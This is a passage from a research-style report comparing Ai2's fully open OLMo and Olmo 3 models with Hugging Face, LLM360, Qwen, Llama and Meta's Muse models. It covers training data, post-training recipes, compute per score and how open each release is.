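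This makes Ai2 dependent on a company whose ownership may change. In September 2026, a month after the agreement, Nvidia struck a deal to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (2026). Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and neutral between makes of hardware, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia already makes most of the chips Ai2 trains on, pays for half of its largest award and publishes competing models. The licences on Ai2's files let anyone copy them to another site, so a change of policy couldn't make the models disappear. But few organisations could host two petabytes for free, and the checkpoints would probably be lost first, because they are large and interest few people.

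### Hugging Face's data and its SmolLM models

Hugging Face also contributed to OLMo 2's training data. The model's code data came from StarCoder, a project that Hugging Face led with the software company ServiceNow. For the later part of training, Ai2 selected web pages with a quality filter that Hugging Face had built for FineWeb, its large web dataset. To make the filter, Hugging Face had one of Meta's Llama models grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value. It then trained a much smaller program to imitate the grades, which needed little enough computing power to run on billions of pages. Ai2 ran this program on pages from a different open dataset, DataComp-LM, which several of its own researchers had helped to build.

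Reusing a filter saves work but also spreads one model's biases. If Llama underrated informal advice or fiction, for example, every developer who uses the filter will tend to leave out that kind of writing. Someone studying OLMo 2 can at least discover this, because the filter and the selected pages are public.

Hugging Face trains its own small models, called SmolLM, and publishes their data and code. Olmicro 2.7B and SmolLM3 3B have nearly the same average score on OlmoBaseEval, 56.5 and 56.7. Olmicro trained on 5.27 trillion tokens in total, and SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens suggests that Olmicro took a little over 40% of the computing that SmolLM3 did.

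Some of that advantage may come from the choice of test. OlmoBaseEval is Ai2's own, and SmolLM3 spent part of its training on five European languages besides English, which hardly helps on these tests. Ai2 compared Olmicro with 37 open base models and estimated that only Falcon-H1, from Abu Dhabi, scored higher for a similar amount of computing. Olmicro does worse than some models that concentrate on mathematics and code, and newer models such as Qwen3.5 handle texts of 32,000 tokens better.

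### LLM360: the same aims, separate work

LLM360 started in December 2023, two months before the first OLMo came out. Its founders, who included researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, wanted developers to publish the full record of a model's training: the data in the order the model saw it, the code, the measurements and the checkpoints. They did so with Amber, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, and with CrystalCoder, which specialises in code.

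Ai2 said that OLMo had narrowed the gap between LLM360's models and Llama 2. In a broader set of tests that Ai2 ran later, the first OLMo averaged 38.3, not far ahead of LLM360's Amber at 35.2, although OLMo had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. OLMo 2, with the same number of weights, averaged 62.9. It had trained on even more text, about 4 trillion tokens, but Ai2 had also greatly changed the data and the recipe.

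LLM360 then built larger models than Ai2. It released K2, with 65 billion weights, in 2024 and a successor with 70 billion in December 2025. (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is unrelated.) In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team (2025) calls the new model the strongest fully open one. Ai2 had launched Olmo 3 a few weeks earlier, so its launch comparison could not include K2-V2, but the K2 Team tested the Olmo 3 models. The table compares K2-V2, on its highest reasoning setting, with the updated Olmo 3.1 Think.

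| Test | Subject | K2-V2 (70B) | Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 80.2 | 73.8 |
| HMMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 71.4 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Minerva | mathematics | 94.5 | 96.4 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 90.0 | 93.8 |
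| MBPP | coding | 84.8 | 91.6 |
| HumanEval | coding | 91.5 | 98.8 |
| LongBench V2 | long documents | 42.6 | 46.5 |

K2-V2 and Olmo each lead on five tests. K2-V2 is clearly better at the hardest mathematics and science, and Olmo at coding. K2-V2 has more than twice as many weights as Olmo 3 and trained on about 12 trillion tokens, twice as many, so it took roughly four times as much computing. But K2-V2 also has more room to improve, because unlike Olmo 3.1 Think it had not been through reinforcement learning. "Strongest fully open model" is a fair description of K2-V2 if computing is ignored, but Olmo looks better per unit of computing.

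The K2 Team justify building a large model by arguing that researchers learn little from experiments on reasoning if the base model is weak. Ai2 is betting with Olmicro that researchers can learn a good deal from small models, and Olmicro's MATH-500 result supports that for mathematics. The two approaches suit different questions, since hardly any university could repeat even one stage of K2-V2's training.

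K2-V2's checkpoints reveal a problem that the final scores would have hidden. The K2 Team asked ten of them to explain quantum entanglement to a small child, a school pupil and a physics student. Near the end of training, the model did this well. After a last stage heavy in mathematics, its output went back and forth about teddy bears, socks and gloves without reaching an answer. The K2 Team found this problem itself, but others can look for the cause because the checkpoints and the data are public.

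Ai2 and LLM360 seem to have worked in parallel, without a joint project or an agreement like the one with Hugging Face, but they use each other's published work. K2-V2's training data include papers from S2ORC, an Ai2 collection, and the K2 Team generated instruction-following exercises with a method similar to Ai2's IFBench. The team also built its testing software on EleutherAI's harness, which Ai2 had used as a model for its own tests two years earlier.

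### Other developers that release data and code

Ai2 isn't the only group that works this way, and it doesn't claim to be. Stanford's Marin publishes its experiments, including the failures, while they are still running. Apertus comes from Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre, so it has the kind of public computing that Ai2 used only once. Nvidia has published large parts of the data for its Nemotron models, and LLM360 used some of that data to post-train K2-V2. Nvidia challenges Ai2's position most of these developers, because it can release data on this scale and also pay for far larger models.

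## How Ai2 builds on and competes with Llama and Chinese models

Ai2 compares its models with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and has also built on both. It developed its post-training recipe on Llama's weights, and a Qwen model generated most of the examples used to train Olmo 3 to reason.

### Tülu, a recipe developed on Llama

Tülu is Ai2's post-training recipe. Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the goal of Tülu 3, released in autumn 2024, was to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3 using Meta's own base model. Both assistants share the same pretraining, so differences between them come from post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over ten tests of 60.7 for the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 and 59.1 for Meta's version, a small gap on tests that Ai2 chose. Tülu did better on school mathematics and safety but worse on the multiple-choice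 exam MMLU.

The recipe has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good answers written by people or other models. In the second, preference tuning, the training program takes a better and a worse answer to the same request and adjusts the weights to favour the better one. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term the Tülu 3 team coined. The model writes its own answers and gets a reward only for those that pass a check. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one and accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. For code, it runs the model's program on test cases.

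In the version that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. The program makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing, so Ai2 drops those groups. Chat requests have no answer key, so Ai2 uses another language model to score the answers.

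After moving the recipe to OLMo 2, Ai2 changed little except the preference data, which it took from permissively licensed models, and the number of reinforcement learning stages. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 assistant averaged 56.5 on the ten tests, about four points below the Llama-based Tülu 3, so the base model still mattered a good deal. At 32 billion weights, OLMo 2 scored 68.8 and Qwen 2.5 scored 68.1.

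### The models that taught Olmo 3 to reason

Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It first learned to do this by imitating about 2.25 million examples, nearly all written by other models, which researchers call teachers.

| Teacher | Developer | What it wrote for Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | Reasoning and answers for most mathematics, science and code, and for requests with precise instructions |
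| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Reasoning and answers for chat, safety and many non-English requests |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | The better answer in each preference pair |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Alibaba | The worse answer in each preference pair |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Test cases for checking code |

Based on the dataset sizes in Ai2's technical report, QwQ-32B generated almost four fifths of the imitation examples for the 32-billion-weight model, and DeepSeek R1 about an eighth. Ai2 had few alternatives, because a teacher model is useful here only if its full reasoning is visible, and few models met that condition. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release many of their models under permissive licences, while Llama's licence adds conditions on use and branding.

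Ai2 created the preference pairs after a failed experiment. It had trained Olmo further on answers from Qwen 3 32B, and Olmo got worse, apparently because it had little left to learn by imitation. Ai2 then paired each of those answers with one from Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many weights. Olmo improved when trained on the contrast between the two, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 75.8 to 81.9 in this stage.

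Some Ai2 models depend on Qwen even more directly, because they start from its weights. Ai2 built the largest of the first Molmo models, from 2024, on Qwen2-72B, and the first version of DR Tulu, a research agent from 2025, on Qwen3-8B. Ai2 can publish its own data and code for these models, but not what Alibaba used for pretraining. The models are therefore only partly open by the standard Ai2 applies to base models.

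Olmo 3 is a harder case, because Ai2 pretrained it from scratch on public data but then trained it further on text from models whose own training data are secret. Ai2 says it releases every data point and dependency used to build Olmo 3. It counts the teacher models' output as data, so it publishes the examples, names the models that wrote them, and leaves out material with non-commercial or unclear licences. The teacher models QwQ and R1 can be downloaded, so outsiders can have them answer the same questions again.

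A researcher who finds an odd habit in Olmo 3 can look for the training examples that taught it, but if the habit came from QwQ-32B, they can't trace it any further. Ai2 removed examples in which the reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values", though this filter will probably miss a subtle slant. Contamination is also a concern, because QwQ-32B comes from the same Qwen2.5 family that seems to have memorised the MATH-500 problems. Ai2 deleted training examples that shared long runs of words with test questions, but it couldn't check whether QwQ had learned its methods from those questions.

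### Scores per unit of computing

The first OLMo scored slightly lower than Meta's Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size, averaging 69.3 against 70.5 on the eight tests in the OLMo paper. With OLMo 2, Ai2 put more weight on comparing models' scores relative to the computing used to train them.

Researchers usually estimate that computing, in FLOPs, as 6 × weights × tokens. When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per weight. OLMo 2 7B has about 7.3 billion weights and trained on 4.05 trillion tokens:

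6 × (7.3 × 10^9) × (4.05 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs

The table shows this estimate beside each base model's average over ten tests, from Walsh and colleagues.

| Base model | FLOPs (× 10^23) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 67.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.6 | 68.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 75.5 |

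(The paper's table of base models prints 16 for Qwen 2.5 32B, the same figure as for the 14-billion-weight model. Its table of assistants gives 35, which agrees with the formula.)

OLMo 2 7B scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B with a quarter of the training computation. Its lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where it scored 67.5 and Llama scored 56.5. Both models average 62.4 on the other tests. Ai2 had noticed that OLMo 2 was poor at mathematics after pretraining, so it added a lot of mathematics near the end of training, including GSM8K's official practice questions. It also used 200 of the test questions to choose the mix of data, and left them out of the final score. This is legitimate, but OLMo 2 7B is better described as matching Llama 3.1 8B than as beating it.

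Matching Llama with a quarter of the computing is still an achievement, but the ratio overstates it. Scores rise more slowly as training continues, and a developer may keep training a small model well past the efficient point because small models take less computing to run. Qwen is the stronger competitor. Qwen 2.5 7B beat OLMo 2 7B by 4.5 points, and OLMo 2 passed it only at 13 billion weights. That larger model took a little over half as much computing to train as Qwen 2.5 7B, but it needs nearly twice as much to generate each token.

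The Qwen estimates are also upper limits. Alibaba said it trained the Qwen 2.5 models on at most 18 trillion tokens and declined to give Ai2 the exact number for each size.

The formula covers only the training of the final base model, so it omits trial runs, failed runs, post-training and the computing used to train the teacher models. By the same formula, Olmo 3 32B took about 11 × 10^23 FLOPs to pretrain, and QwQ-32B, one of its teachers, took about 35 × 10^23, roughly three times as much. It would be unfair to count all of QwQ's computing toward Olmo's total, since Alibaba had trained QwQ anyway and anyone can use it. But a developer without such teachers could not expect to match Olmo 3's reasoning scores with the same amount of computing.

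### Olmo 3 against Qwen 3

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 32B on about 5.8 trillion tokens, compared with about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. After launching Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 continued the model's reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Test | Subject | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 76.8 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
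| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| OMEGA | mathematics | 50.6 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | coding | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 89.0 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
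| AlpacaEval 2 | chat | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Olmo 3.1 leads on eight of the 17 tests that Ai2 reports and Qwen 3 on nine, but several gaps are too small to mean much. Olmo's biggest lead, on IFBench, deserves the least weight because Ai2 wrote that test, and about 30% of the questions Ai2 used for reinforcement learning were practice in following precise instructions. Qwen's leads on GPQA and MMLU fit its larger number of pretraining tokens, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. For the smaller models, Ai2 offers another explanation, that Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen models to imitate its largest one.

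The extra weeks of training improved mathematics and instruction following but lowered the chat score by five points. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing resources, while the scores were still rising.

Alibaba hasn't released the base model for Qwen 3 32B, so Ai2 couldn't compare it with Olmo 3's. The Olmo 3 base model scored slightly below the older Qwen 2.5 32B in mathematics (61.9 against 64.7) and well below it in coding (39.7 against 48.3). It did about as well in mathematics as Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice as many weights.

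### Random rewards and the case for open data

A 2025 experiment with Qwen gave researchers a good reason to want a model's training data as well as its weights. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Olmo 3, trained models on mathematics using reinforcement learning but assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, even though random rewards shouldn't teach a model any mathematics. Correct rewards raised it by about 29 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models generally gained little or nothing from random rewards.

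Many researchers had tested new training methods on Qwen alone, but if random rewards produce most of the gain, a gain on Qwen is poor evidence that a method works. Shao and colleagues thought the training had brought out something Qwen could already do. They noticed that Qwen often wrote code while solving a problem, and did so more often after the training. Ai2 points to another possible cause, that Qwen had seen the test questions before the reinforcement learning began. The two explanations could both be true, and they are hard to separate without Alibaba's data.

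Ai2 built the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models for this kind of question. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-weight base model, skipping the imitation and preference stages, and made versions for mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix. Ai2 also removed practice questions that overlapped with the base model's training text. If random rewards raise Olmo's score, simple memorisation is therefore a much less likely reason.

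Olmo 3's checkpoints also let researchers test how "midtraining" affects later reinforcement learning. In this stage, between pretraining and the long-text stage, the model trains on 100 billion tokens of selected text, rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Midtraining raised the 7-billion-weight model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. A model's apparent ability to improve through reinforcement learning may therefore come from a small amount of text late in training, which the makers of open-weight models usually keep private. Researchers can start reinforcement learning from the Olmo checkpoints before and after midtraining and compare the results.

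RL-Zero starts from a base model that hasn't been post-trained but has seen step-by-step reasoning, because its midtraining text deliberately includes reasoning examples. The starting point is therefore not perfectly clean, but the examples are public, so a researcher can remove them and repeat midtraining.

### Llama's retreat and China's lead

When Ai2 made Tülu 3 in 2024, Llama was the obvious model to build on. A year later, Ai2's main teacher models were Chinese, and other developers had also moved toward Chinese models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes 2025 as the end of Llama, when Qwen replaced it as the default choice.

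Lambert had already responded by launching the "American DeepSeek Project" on 4 July 2025, which called for a fully open American model on a par with the best public models within two years. "I want to do this at Ai2," he told The New Stack, as Price (2025) reports in *Nathan Lambert’s ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*. That August he renamed it the ATOM Project, for American Truly Open Models. The project is a public campaign for investment and doesn't train models itself. Lambert has since left Ai2.

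The project's figures may be its most useful product so far. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead. By March 2026, Chinese models led by more than 400 million downloads from Hugging Face. Downloads are a rough measure, because automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly, but Lambert and Brand also measured how many new models developers derive from each family and how much paid use it gets.

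Meta gave up on Llama in April 2026, when its new Superintelligence Labs released Muse Spark, a proprietary model that Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls a clean break from the Llama family. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. In an essay published with the release, Mark Zuckerberg argued that America needs open models to challenge the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

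In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Its licence limits commercial use. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, that companies selling access to the model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. He lists both Muse and Llama as open-weight models. Meta therefore competes with Ai2 again in releasing weights, but not in releasing data.

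Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, but Amazon's Ergo took that place on 1 December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind, which puts the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so it depends partly on the date of the count. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it was only 71 days behind.

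Lambert's judgement that Olmo is far from the frontier applies even among models of its own size, and the leading models are far larger than anything Ai2 has trained. Olmo 3.1 roughly matched Qwen 3 32B, but Alibaba had released that model about eight months earlier and has since released Qwen 3.5. Olmo competes instead with other fully open models, and is at or near the top of that group for its size. Few such models exist. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

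Olmo does have a following among researchers. Lambert wrote that on a visit to a leading university he heard many graduate students say they were building on it. Ai2 can also still beat Chinese developers at narrower tasks. DR Tulu 2, released on 1 December 2026, is an agent with 4 billion weights that searches for sources and writes up an answer. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, it outscored Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch by an average of 9.7 points on ten benchmarks. This time Ai2 trained the agent by reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate a stronger model. The agent searched a stored collection of web pages during training, which cut the cost of searches in Ai2's experiments from $4,548 to $17.52.
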